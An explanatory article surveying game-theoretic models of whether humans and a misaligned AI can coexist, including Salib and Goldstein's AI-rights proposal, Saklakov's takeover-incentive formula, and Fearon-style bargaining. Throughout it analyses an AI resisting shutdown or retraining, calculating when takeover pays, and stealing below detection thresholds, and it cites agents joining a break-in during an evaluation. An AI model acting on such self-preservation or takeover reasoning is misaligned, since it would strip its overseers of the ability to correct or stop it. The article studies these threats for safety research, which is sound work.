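# Game-theoretic models of coexistence between humans and a powerful AI under centralised or decentralised control

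## What do these models describe, and what do "centralised" and "decentralised" mean?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the last few years, a small group of economists, philosophers and legal scholars have used it to study whether humans could coexist with one or more AI systems that have different goals and are at least as capable as people, perhaps far more so. Coexistence, in the broad sense, means that humans survive and neither side destroys or permanently disempowers the other. These scholars also ask whether the answer depends on whether one AI or several hold power, and on whether few people or many control them.

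The field is young. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, say they know of no earlier formal model of competition between humans and human-level AI than the one in their law-review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Much of the other work is still in preprint.

### Players, payoffs and a small example

These models usually have one or more AIs and a single player representing all humans. Treating humans as one player is a large simplification, given how differently eight billion people may fare. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) adds a government. Thompson starts with humans who can use the state to punish an AI that steals, then removes that power to examine what restraints remain.

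Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for a claim about its behaviour. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers preferences from behaviour. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they have goals, sometimes ones their developers never intended, and implies nothing about their inner states. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume even less. In their model, behaviour that helps a line of AI systems multiply becomes common, whether or not any system deliberates about it.

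Suppose, as an invented example, that humans sell an AI electricity every month and the AI sells humans drug designs. Each side either delivers what it promised or cheats by taking the goods and sending nothing back. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI delivers | AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans deliver** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
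| **Humans cheat** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI delivers, humans earn 5 by cheating and 3 by delivering. If the AI cheats, they earn 1 by cheating and 0 by delivering. The AI faces the same payoffs. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1, although both would get 3 if they delivered. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual delivery is not, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cheating. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law will push humans and advanced AI into a much deadlier version, where the equivalent of cheating is an attempt to disempower or destroy the other side.

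If the exchange happens every month, with no last month, it becomes a repeated game, and each side has to weigh later payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, δ, measures patience as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next month is worth 2.7 today, and the same payoff a month later is worth 2.43. A payoff of 3 every month for ever, starting this month, is worth 3/(1 − δ) today.

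Suppose both sides deliver until somebody cheats, and from then on neither ever delivers again. (The name for this is a grim trigger strategy.) A cheat earns 5 once and 1 in every later month. Delivering is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

An AI with δ = 0.9 keeps delivering, because delivering is worth 30 to it and cheating is worth 14. If δ is 0.2, the AI cheats, since cheating is then worth 5.25 and delivering 3.75.

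Every result of this kind has two limits. First, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat every month, cheating every month is still an equilibrium, however patient they are. Second, the deal depends on the threat that a cheated side will stop trading, which it can do after losing a month's electricity but not after being destroyed.

### One word, three questions

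Someone who says that power over AI should stay decentralised may want many AIs, so that no single system dominates. They may instead want many people to have a say over AI, even if everybody uses the same system. Or they may object to any central authority that can enforce rules on everyone. People can easily switch between these meanings mid-argument without noticing. Four invented worlds show that a world can be decentralised in one of these senses and centralised in another.

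| World | AIs that hold power | People who control them | One enforcer over everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI runs public administration everywhere and obeys an elected assembly | One | The voters | Yes |
| One AI has escaped its developers and can overrule anybody | One | Nobody | Yes, the AI itself |
| Three dictators each own an AI as strong as the others' | Three | Three people | No |
| A million firms each run an AI, and a world republic can shut any of them down | A million | Very many | Yes, the republic |

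In the world of a million firms, the AIs and their ownership are decentralised, but enforcement is completely centralised. The world of the three dictators has no central enforcer, but almost nobody in it has any say. A campaigner for decentralisation could cite either world as an example. The questions constrain each other somewhat. An AI that can overrule everyone is itself an enforcer, so a world cannot have one dominant AI and no enforcement.

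A world is unipolar when one AI holds decisive power, and multipolar when several AIs hold power and none can overrule the rest. Writers on AI borrowed these terms from international relations, where they describe great powers, and combined them with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

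Bostrom counts a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent AI that nobody can thwart as possible singletons. He also includes scattered, separate cultures that have all come to hold the same values. A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. So "singleton" mainly refers to enforcement at the top, and "unipolar" is narrower because it requires the one on top to be an AI. The republic with its million firms is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though its AIs are multipolar.

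Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines the term more precisely as having an effective counter to every possible move by one's opponents. An AI can be the strongest in the world by a wide margin and still not meet this definition.

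It is not always clear whether a group of AI agents should count as one AI or many. Lo and Zhao report that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation with about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Copies of one model may share the same hardware and the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix how a model behaves), so one fault can disable them all. Yet in the break-in, some agents joined and others did not. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein avoids the question by letting "the AI" be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union of different systems that have agreed to act together. This is sensible for a game-theoretic model, where copies count as one player if they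 choose as one and as separate players if they can betray each other.

The number of people in control matters because it can change who the players are. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party in the bargain is whoever controls the tool, so the worry becomes whether those people care about everyone else rather than whether an AI cares about humans. Similarly, if laws still protect people who can no longer enforce them, something else must be enforcing those laws, either another AI or a constraint built into the first one, and the outcome depends on how that enforcer treats humans.

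### Three standards for coexistence

Authors also differ over what counts as success. The weakest standard is that humans survive. Lo and Zhao study coexistence in this sense, meaning that both populations continue to exist.

Another standard is the absence of war, which Goldstein defines broadly as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict" fought to achieve some goal. This differs from survival, because humanity could survive a war with an AI, as it has survived every war so far, or die out without one. In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, evolution can favour AI systems that do some good for humans, but too little to stop the human population from shrinking.

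The most demanding of the three requires humans to end up at least as well off as they were before the AI existed, a level of welfare called the pre-AI baseline. This baseline differs from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, and Mohseni's argument depends on the difference. In bargaining theory, each party has a reason to refuse any deal worse than its disagreement point, but no guarantee of doing as well as it did before the parties met.

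As an illustration, suppose human welfare was 100 before AI and would fall to 40 if talks broke down, because the AI would then outbid people for land, energy and materials. The AI offers terms that would leave humans at 55. Humans are right to accept, since 55 is better than 40, and the AI also prefers a deal to the trouble of a breakdown. Both sides agree willingly and without violence, but human welfare is still 45 per cent lower than it was before AI.

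So a peaceful agreement can meet the survival and no-war standards but fail the baseline standard. Whether it also counts as coexistence in the broad sense depends on how much power people keep. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) centres its case for concern on the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which can happen without extinction. Carlsmith meant disempowerment imposed by AI systems outside human control, and he did not assume that humans ought always to keep power. In Thompson's example, an AI that enslaves humans might still provide food, healthcare and schooling, because healthy and educated slaves produce more. Those people would survive, possibly without a war, but they would not be coexisting with the AI in any meaningful sense.

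One weakness of the baseline is that it ignores how the gains are split, so a world in which humans go from 100 to 101 while the AI takes a million meets the baseline. Mohseni does not defend it as the right moral standard, and notes that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. He uses it because people who expect humans and AI to benefit each other are promising at least this much.

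### Why the AI is misaligned, and why these are not forecasts

In nearly all of these models the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals give human welfare too little weight or none. Thompson sets the weight at exactly zero. His AI's goal is to make something like paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Mohseni lets the weight vary from 0 to 1. For Salib and Goldstein, a partial mismatch is enough to cause conflict. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, which gives the first AI a reason to resist. None of these models requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

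One reason for the assumption is that there would be hardly any game to study without it, since an AI that wanted exactly what humans want would have no conflict with them. The assumption may also well be true. Salib and Goldstein argue that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and they cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. These tests show that such resistance can occur, but they are weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would want. The assumption also sets a hard test for trade and law. If either can protect people from an AI that gives them no weight, then their safety does not depend on getting the AI's values right.

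The models differ more in how powerful they assume the AI to be, and Goldstein and Thompson disagree about whether game theory applies at all when the AI is far stronger than humans. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply to a dramatically stronger AI, just as they don't apply to a person who steps on an anthill, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a conflict. Thompson applies them even to an unstoppable AI, arguing that it has a reason for restraint as long as humans produce something it wants. The dispute is partly about whether humans will keep producing something the AI wants, which no theorem can settle.

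These models are thought experiments with explicit assumptions, not forecasts. Carlsmith, by contrast, did make a forecast. He split his argument into six premises, assigned a rough probability to each, and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Mohseni gives no such estimate, and proves instead that if humans lose their leverage, they stay above the baseline only if the AI cares about them enough. Mohseni explicitly assumes that more capable AI will need humans less and be harmed less by anything they can do to it. Takahashi also avoids predicting which future will happen, and states that the aim is to find the points where possible futures diverge.

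In the electricity example, the outcome can depend heavily on the inputs. With a payoff of 5 for cheating, any AI with a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 could sustain the deal. If that payoff rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 7/9, or about 0.78. An AI with δ = 0.6 would therefore break the deal if the payoff were 10, but not if it were 5. Nobody has measured the cheating payoff or the discount factor for an AI of the kind these models describe.

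## When do an AI and humans do better by trading than by attacking?

In the electricity example, a side that cheats gains a month's free goods. It gains much more if it can destroy its partner and take everything the partner owns. Peace then depends on whether all future trade is worth more than what the attacker could take.

### Why attack pays under today's law

Salib and Goldstein model this choice as a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it, which means leaving it alone. Attacking means trying to disable the other side for good. For humans, this includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

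| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the payoffs from the electricity example multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is the better move whatever the other side does, just as cheating was there. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

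Mutual attack follows logically from the order of the payoffs, whatever their exact sizes, and that order rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, fighting destroys some of them, striking works better than only defending, and a war in which both sides strike destroys the most. Classic models of conflict between great powers look much the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other kinds of game might fit humans and AI, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

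The argument for these payoffs starts from property law. An AI system belongs to the company that made it, and any computing time it spends on its own goals is a loss to that company. The company would keep all the gains from replacing the AI with a more obedient system, but if the AI fought back, it would endanger everyone likely to side with the company, possibly all of humanity. The company therefore has a reason to take risks that other people would bear. Threatening penalties doesn't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing left to lose.

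### Why a right not to be harmed is fragile

One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals rewritten without good reason. Owners could still make an AI work for them all day. In this version of the game, humans either exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI either obeys or attacks. Salib and Goldstein assume that the right moves 1,500 points from humans to an obedient AI, so that exploitation gives humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI now prefers obeying (1,500) to attacking (1,000), and humans still prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000), so with these numbers the right prevents the war.

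They reject it anyway, because small changes to the numbers undo the result. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI attacks. It also has to be less than 2,000, or humans would rather leave the AI alone, in which case the AI does best by attacking them. Oddly, humans who became kinder to the AI would be less safe. If an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit falls to 999 and no transfer meets both conditions.

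The claim that the right may then have no effect at all is slightly too strong. If the transfer is 1,100, for example, neither side has a single best move. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and the AI attacks about 9 per cent of the time, which is much better than certain war but still a terrible risk.

The other problem is credibility. Humans give something up for as long as they honour this right, and they give up more if the right is more generous. An AI could reasonably expect humans to withdraw it eventually, which brings back the original game and its incentive to attack.

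### How contracts replace one large gamble with many small deals

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. A contract makes cheating less profitable because the cheated side can sue to recover what it is owed. In their example, if one side delivers and the other does not, both end up with a payoff of 2 after the lawsuit. Without a contract, the cheat would get 5 and the victim 0. With one, each side does better by delivering, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other side delivers and 2 rather than 1 if it does not. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. If the AI could not sue for damage, an owner could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad deal.

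A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. The incentive for peace has to come from ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. An attack gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the total payoff from trade exceeds the payoff from attacking after 1,667 deals (3 × 1,667 = 5,001).

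Discounting matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow. In a footnote, they say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins. But an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), and at δ = 0.99 that is only 300, however long the trade lasts. Trade beats an attack worth 5,000 only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000, which means δ ≥ 0.9994 per deal.

How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. With one deal a day, it needs a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which is not very patient, but with one deal a month it needs about 0.993, which is very patient. In general, an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 will keep the peace if each year's trade is worth at least 5 per cent of what it would get from a successful attack.

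The model makes trade look safer than it is by fixing an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as though attacking wiped out everything it had earned before. A real AI could trade for ten years, keep its earnings and attack in the eleventh. In the three-round game in the article's appendix, each round of cooperation earns 4, for a total of 12, and a successful attack earns 10. If the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Both sides would foresee this, and the peace would unravel backwards from the last round. An endless series of deals can survive the change, but only because an attack would always sacrifice future trade.

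Even when trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by waiting. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each has to trust the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the natural choice because both sides gain so much more from it, but this depends on the size of the gain. If the trade is worth 5,001, each side should cooperate only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will not attack. That threshold falls to 50 per cent if the trade is worth 6,000, and to 20 per cent if it is worth 9,000.

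This is why they want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could make a weak AI work for nothing, so paying it is a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intent. They would not give AIs every human right. Rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make humans less safe, since an AI could use them to gain power quickly or in secret.

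The evidence cited that trade promotes peace comes from studies of humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but neither concerns a trading partner that might soon be able to do without the other side.

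### When is it worth punishing a theft?

An AI could also steal without trying to destroy anybody. In Thompson's simplest game, the AI moves first and either buys zinc from humans or steals it. If it steals, humans can let the theft go, or take the zinc back and punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or computing, or cutting off its internet access. Thompson assumes the punishment is severe enough to leave the AI worse off than if it had traded. But humans might not go through with it, because they would lose something by punishing the AI too.

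Suppose, for illustration, that humans lose 10 if they let the AI steal the zinc and 4 if they recover it and punish the AI. They will punish theft, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing the AI, they do better to accept the theft, so the AI steals. The AI trades only if humans would lose less by punishing theft than by accepting it, however severe the penalty would be for the AI.

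Small thefts therefore go unpunished. If punishing the AI lowers humans' payoff by 4, the AI can safely take 3. Thompson accepts this and compares it to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But his game contains only one theft. If the AI could take 3 every week, humans would have a reason to punish it once at a loss to deter later thefts.

He also assumes that humans always notice a theft. If they catch only some thefts, the size of the penalty matters again. Suppose the AI gets 6 from trading, 10 from an unnoticed theft and −10 from a punished one. It will trade only if humans catch at least one theft in five.

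Despite an apparent contradiction, this result is compatible with Salib and Goldstein's claim that penalties cannot deter an AI, because Thompson's AI has an income from trade and so has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein likewise argue that, under their own proposal, courts can fine an AI once it owns property, with larger fines for more serious offences.

### What if humans might switch the AI off?

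These trading games assume that an AI that keeps its bargains is safe from humans. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) drops that assumption. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In the paper's model, the AI earns a reward r in every period that it operates. While it remains under human control, there is a fixed chance p in each period that humans will switch it off permanently. It can end this risk with a takeover, which always succeeds, but it loses one period's reward and a further amount C.

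Cooperating for ever is worth r/(1 − δ(1 − p)) to the AI, because it keeps earning only if it survives each period. Taking over at once is worth δr/(1 − δ) − C. Saklakov calls the difference Δ, the AI's incentive to confront humans:

Δ = δr/(1 − δ) − C − r/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Saklakov writes γ for the discount factor δ. The AI does better by taking over if Δ is positive and by cooperating if Δ is negative. Greater losses from conflict lower Δ, and a higher chance of shutdown raises it.

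With r set at 1, C is the number of periods of reward that the AI gives up by fighting. The table gives the largest C at which takeover still benefits the AI, rounded to whole periods. Saklakov calculates the values for δ = 0.99 with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and for δ = 0.9 with a 10 per cent chance. The others follow from the same formula.

| Patience (δ) | 0.1% chance of shutdown per period | 1% chance | 10% chance |
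|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never pays | Never pays | 4 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 49 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 908 | 989 |

An AI with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown would give up as much as 49 periods of reward to escape human control. If δ were 0.9, it would not fight over the same risk even if fighting carried no penalty.

The table also shows that, under Saklakov's own formula, many misaligned AIs do better by cooperating, either because they are impatient or because they would lose too much in a conflict. This contradicts a broader claim in the same paper, based on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about randomly chosen goals, that almost any misaligned AI would eventually take over. Saklakov also proves that an aligned AI never takes over, but this is true almost by definition because he represents alignment as an enormous value of C.

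### Does patience help or hurt?

Patience supports peace in the trading games but undermines it in Saklakov's model. He proves that if there is any chance of shutdown, Δ rises with δ and grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what an attack ends. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack ends a stream of income from trade, so a more patient AI has more to lose by attacking. In Saklakov's, it ends human control, which threatens the AI's income. He also assumes that the AI earns as much alone as it did alongside humans, so it loses no income when trade with them stops.

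To combine the two effects, suppose the AI earns 1 per period alongside humans but only 0.5 alone, and loses 1 by taking over. If humans never switch it off, Δ is −6.5 at δ = 0.9 and −51.5 at δ = 0.99, so patience makes peace more secure. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, Δ is −1.75 at δ = 0.99 but about +408 at δ = 0.999. This very patient AI would give up half its income to escape a small risk of shutdown in each period, because humans would almost certainly switch it off eventually.

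The more patient an AI is, the more it favours whichever income lasts longer. Its patience is therefore a reason for hope only if humans can make its future under human control about as secure as its future without them.

The risk of failure also affects whether attacking is worthwhile. If a failed takeover ended in shutdown, and the AI again earned 1 per period with or without humans, then an AI with δ = 0.99, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and a takeover cost of 1 would need about a 52 per cent chance of success to justify attacking. At δ = 0.999, it would need only about 9 per cent. A real AI might also wait for better odds, which Saklakov acknowledges would complicate his analysis.

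### Is peace impossible when Δ is zero or more?

Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. He concludes that no stable peace exists when Δ is zero or more, because the AI has nothing to lose by fighting and humans, knowing this, strike first. When Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, but humans who wrongly suspect the AI may still strike.

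His argument is informal, and it works without further assumptions only when Δ is above zero. At exactly zero, the AI gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, and humans gain nothing by shutting down an AI that cooperates, so cooperation is an equilibrium by the usual definition. Ruling this out requires assuming that humans won't rely on an AI that is indifferent between cooperating and fighting.

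A deeper difficulty is that Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown fixed even when humans choose to trust. If trusting the AI meant never switching it off, p would be zero and Δ would equal −C − r, which is negative for every AI in the model, so peace would always be possible. Peace can fail because humans who trust the AI now may change their minds later, and they cannot bind themselves not to. Political scientists use commitment problems of this kind to explain many wars between states.

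In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) replies that the AI might also escape shutdown by cooperating with humans while it builds its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars, since machines do not need air or mild weather. At first it would depend on Earth for precision parts, so it would lose a lot by fighting and gain a lot by cooperating. As its own factories replaced Earth's supply, humans would lose the power to switch it off, and it would no longer have that reason to fight them. Potapov claims that this widens the range of conditions in which Δ is negative.

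He argues this without proving a theorem, but Saklakov's formula can illustrate it. With δ = 0.99, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, a takeover cost of 20 and no way off Earth, Δ is about +29 and the AI attacks. If 20 periods of cooperation would instead make the AI permanently safe from shutdown, cooperating is worth about 84 rather than 50, and Δ falls to about −5, so the AI cooperates.

If humans see the AI's independence coming and become more nervous, the chance of shutdown might rise to 5 per cent in each of those 20 periods. Δ would then climb to about +38, higher than it was with no way off Earth. Potapov concedes that his route to peace works only if humans cooperate too, and that they may be unable to promise their cooperation. He doesn't claim that it would make the AI benevolent. How an independent AI would treat the people left on Earth still depends on its goals.

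### Assumptions the models share

All of these models treat humanity as a single player. Yet Salib and Goldstein's explanation of the conflict depends on a company that profits from shutting down an AI while others bear the risk. Splitting up the human side can change the result. Suppose one authority holds the off switch and there is a 0.1 per cent chance per period that it will use it. With δ = 0.99, the AI gains from takeover if it loses less than 8 units of payoff in the attempt. If a hundred independent authorities each have such a switch, the combined chance of shutdown rises to about 9.5 per cent per period, and the threshold rises to about 89 units. But the AI would then have to disable a hundred switches, and would presumably lose more in doing so.

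AIs may not act as one player either. Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level AI could well act as one, because its copies would share the same goals and could coordinate. Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that if several AIs exist, a single one with Δ of zero or more could draw everyone into conflict.

Attack is also all or nothing in every game except Thompson's. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a limited attack would leave the other side able to hit back, so a rational attacker would go for total victory. That seems right for an AI already set on war. But an AI might also take a little at a time, staying below the level at which humans respond, and these models of takeover cannot represent that.

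Both sides are also assumed to know the payoffs. Saklakov's result requires humans to know whether Δ is negative, but he argues later in the same paper that working this out for an advanced AI could be computationally intractable. Humans would then have to guess. If they could lose everything by guessing wrong, they might shut down many AIs that would never have attacked.

Salib and Goldstein deliberately limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, where they expect it to work. These AIs could threaten humans but would still lose something in a war and gain from trade. Weak AIs are no threat. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about an AI that could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from humans, since it would have no reason to honour any contract.

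However, their proposal could help an AI move from moderate to high power, because the money it earns can buy computing, weapons and influence. They suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and punishing violations harshly even when nobody has been harmed yet. They also suggest preparing ways to make an AI lose more from war, such as an imperfect off switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. Thompson's game suggests that the ban may be hard to enforce, because humans punish when an offence harms them more than punishing it would, and an AI that secretly makes itself stronger may do them no harm until it is too strong to punish.

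## Why might an AI and humans fight when both would lose by it?

In the games described so far, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Real opponents can also divide what they would otherwise fight over. War destroys some of it, so a settlement could give each side more than it could expect to win by fighting. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational states from reaching such a settlement, and Goldstein asks the same question about humans and AI.

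### The deals both sides prefer to war

Suppose the AI and humans are in dispute over a prize worth 1, such as the world's supply of energy and computing. If they fight, the AI wins the whole prize with probability p and humans win it otherwise. War costs the AI an amount a and costs humans an amount h. (Saklakov used p for the chance of a shutdown, but here it is the AI's chance of victory.)

The AI expects p − a from a war, so it accepts any larger share. Humans expect 1 − p − h, so they let the AI have any share smaller than p + h. If x is the AI's share, both sides prefer a deal to war when

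p − a < x < p + h.

This range is a + h wide, which is the total the two sides would lose by fighting. If that total is above zero, some deal is better for both sides than war.

Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI then expects 0.2 from war and humans expect 0.6, which adds up to 0.8 because war destroys the rest. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 of the prize leaves both better off. If the AI's chance of winning is 90 per cent, that range becomes 0.8 to 1. A stronger AI can demand better terms, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight.

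Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, that they recognise there is some true chance of victory, and that neither likes to gamble. He thinks few leaders have enjoyed gambling with their country's survival, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI's attitude to risk would depend on its training and could be very different. If the whole prize is worth 1, an AI whose project needs nearly all the energy on Earth might value 60 per cent of it at only 0.2. A war at even odds is worth 0.4 to this AI, after costs of 0.1. Humans with the same costs will let it have 60 per cent at most, so no division is better than war for both sides.

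### Disagreeing about who would win

The range of deals both sides would accept can also vanish because they estimate the AI's chance of winning differently. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 70 per cent, humans put it at 40 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The AI then holds out for at least 0.6 of the prize, while humans offer no more than 0.5. When both sides are too optimistic, no deal is possible if the gap between their estimates exceeds their combined losses from fighting.

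Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually common between humans and AI. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), but nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have no earlier wars to learn from. Much of the fighting might happen on computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to a machine. Developers also know little about how their systems reach their goals, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere.

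However, these are reasons the outcome would be hard to predict, and two sides can be equally unsure without disagreeing. Goldstein anticipates this objection and answers that humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, that many humans will be overconfident because they don't believe an AI could be a serious opponent, and that both sides have reasons to bluff.

Fearon argues that two fully rational opponents with the same information should agree on who would probably win a war. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't and have a reason not to reveal it, since otherwise they could resolve the disagreement by sharing it. Russia, for example, underrated Japan's army before their war of 1904. Japan could not correct the mistake by announcing how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plans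 would have made them less likely to work. An AI that could win by exploiting a software flaw unknown to humans would have the same problem, because humans would repair the flaw if the AI revealed it.

By Fearon's standard, the difficulty of measuring an AI's strength causes war only if the AI knows that strength better than humans do and has a reason to misrepresent it. Human overconfidence is a mistake in reasoning, so it fits poorly with Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. Overconfidence could still start a war, because governments can command armies without being fully rational.

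### Why a rising AI cannot promise to stay generous

Fearon's other main cause of war is that one side is getting stronger and cannot commit to keeping today's terms. This can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken or hiding anything.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. The sides can fight at most once, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the prize in every period that remains. The AI would win a war today with probability 0.3, so humans expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting now. The table compares this with what they can get by waiting.

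| AI's chance of winning next period | Humans' payoff from fighting now | Humans' highest payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.9, a war in the second period would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to humans. The AI could then demand the whole prize, and humans would gain nothing by resisting. Even if the AI gave them the entire first-period prize for waiting, they would get only 1.0 in total, so they do better to fight now.

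If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, a later war would be worth 0.4 to humans, so the AI would have to leave them at least that much. Humans could then get as much as 1.4 by waiting, which makes peace possible. The AI would have to let them keep at least 0.9 of the first-period prize, but it could still get as much as 0.7 over the two periods, compared with 0.5 from fighting.

Even when the AI's chance of winning a war is going to reach 0.9, both sides would do better under a peace deal that gave the AI 0.3 of the prize in each period. The AI would get 0.6 in total and humans would get 1.4. But in the second period the AI would gain by breaking the deal and taking everything. Humans can foresee this, so they can't rely on the AI's promise when they decide whether to fight.

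The humans in this example are a declining power, and as Fearon stresses, a declining power fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. They do not expect the AI ever to attack them, and nobody misjudges the odds. Better tests of AI capabilities would therefore not prevent this kind of war, and might make it happen sooner by showing humans that they were losing power.

Making war more destructive may not prevent it either. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise to 0.9, humans would still fight now even if war reduced their payoff by 0.3. Waiting would be at least as good for them only if war reduced it by 0.4 or more.

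Adding a third period can also turn the peaceful case into war. Suppose the AI's chance of winning remains 0.5 in that period, and the AI always takes the best terms it can get. Humans then expect 2.0 from fighting at once and at most 1.9 from waiting, so they fight. The AI can compensate them for waiting only out of today's prize, while the winner of a war takes the prize in all three periods.

Fearon's own version has no last period. The declining side fights whenever

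δp₂ − p₁ > h(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, a current chance of 0.3 and a war that costs humans 0.1, they fight if the AI's chance is about to rise above roughly 0.33. If war cost them as much as five periods' prizes, the limit would still be only about 0.39. Above six periods' prizes, they would never fight.

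This makes h very important, and for humans it might be enormous. The formula treats losing a war as no worse than peacefully losing the whole prize, apart from the added harm h. If defeat meant extinction and a bad peace meant poverty, most people would presumably accept a much larger shift in power before they risked war.

### Why sudden jumps are the worst case

Peace is easier to keep when power shifts more slowly. If the AI's chance of winning in the three-period example rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and then to 0.5, instead of jumping straight to 0.5, humans can get 2.1 by waiting. That is more than the 2.0 they expect from fighting, so peace becomes possible again.

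Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capabilities "may be among the most dangerous" shifts in power. He relies on a later paper by Fearon, which argues that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their terms peacefully if power shifts smoothly.

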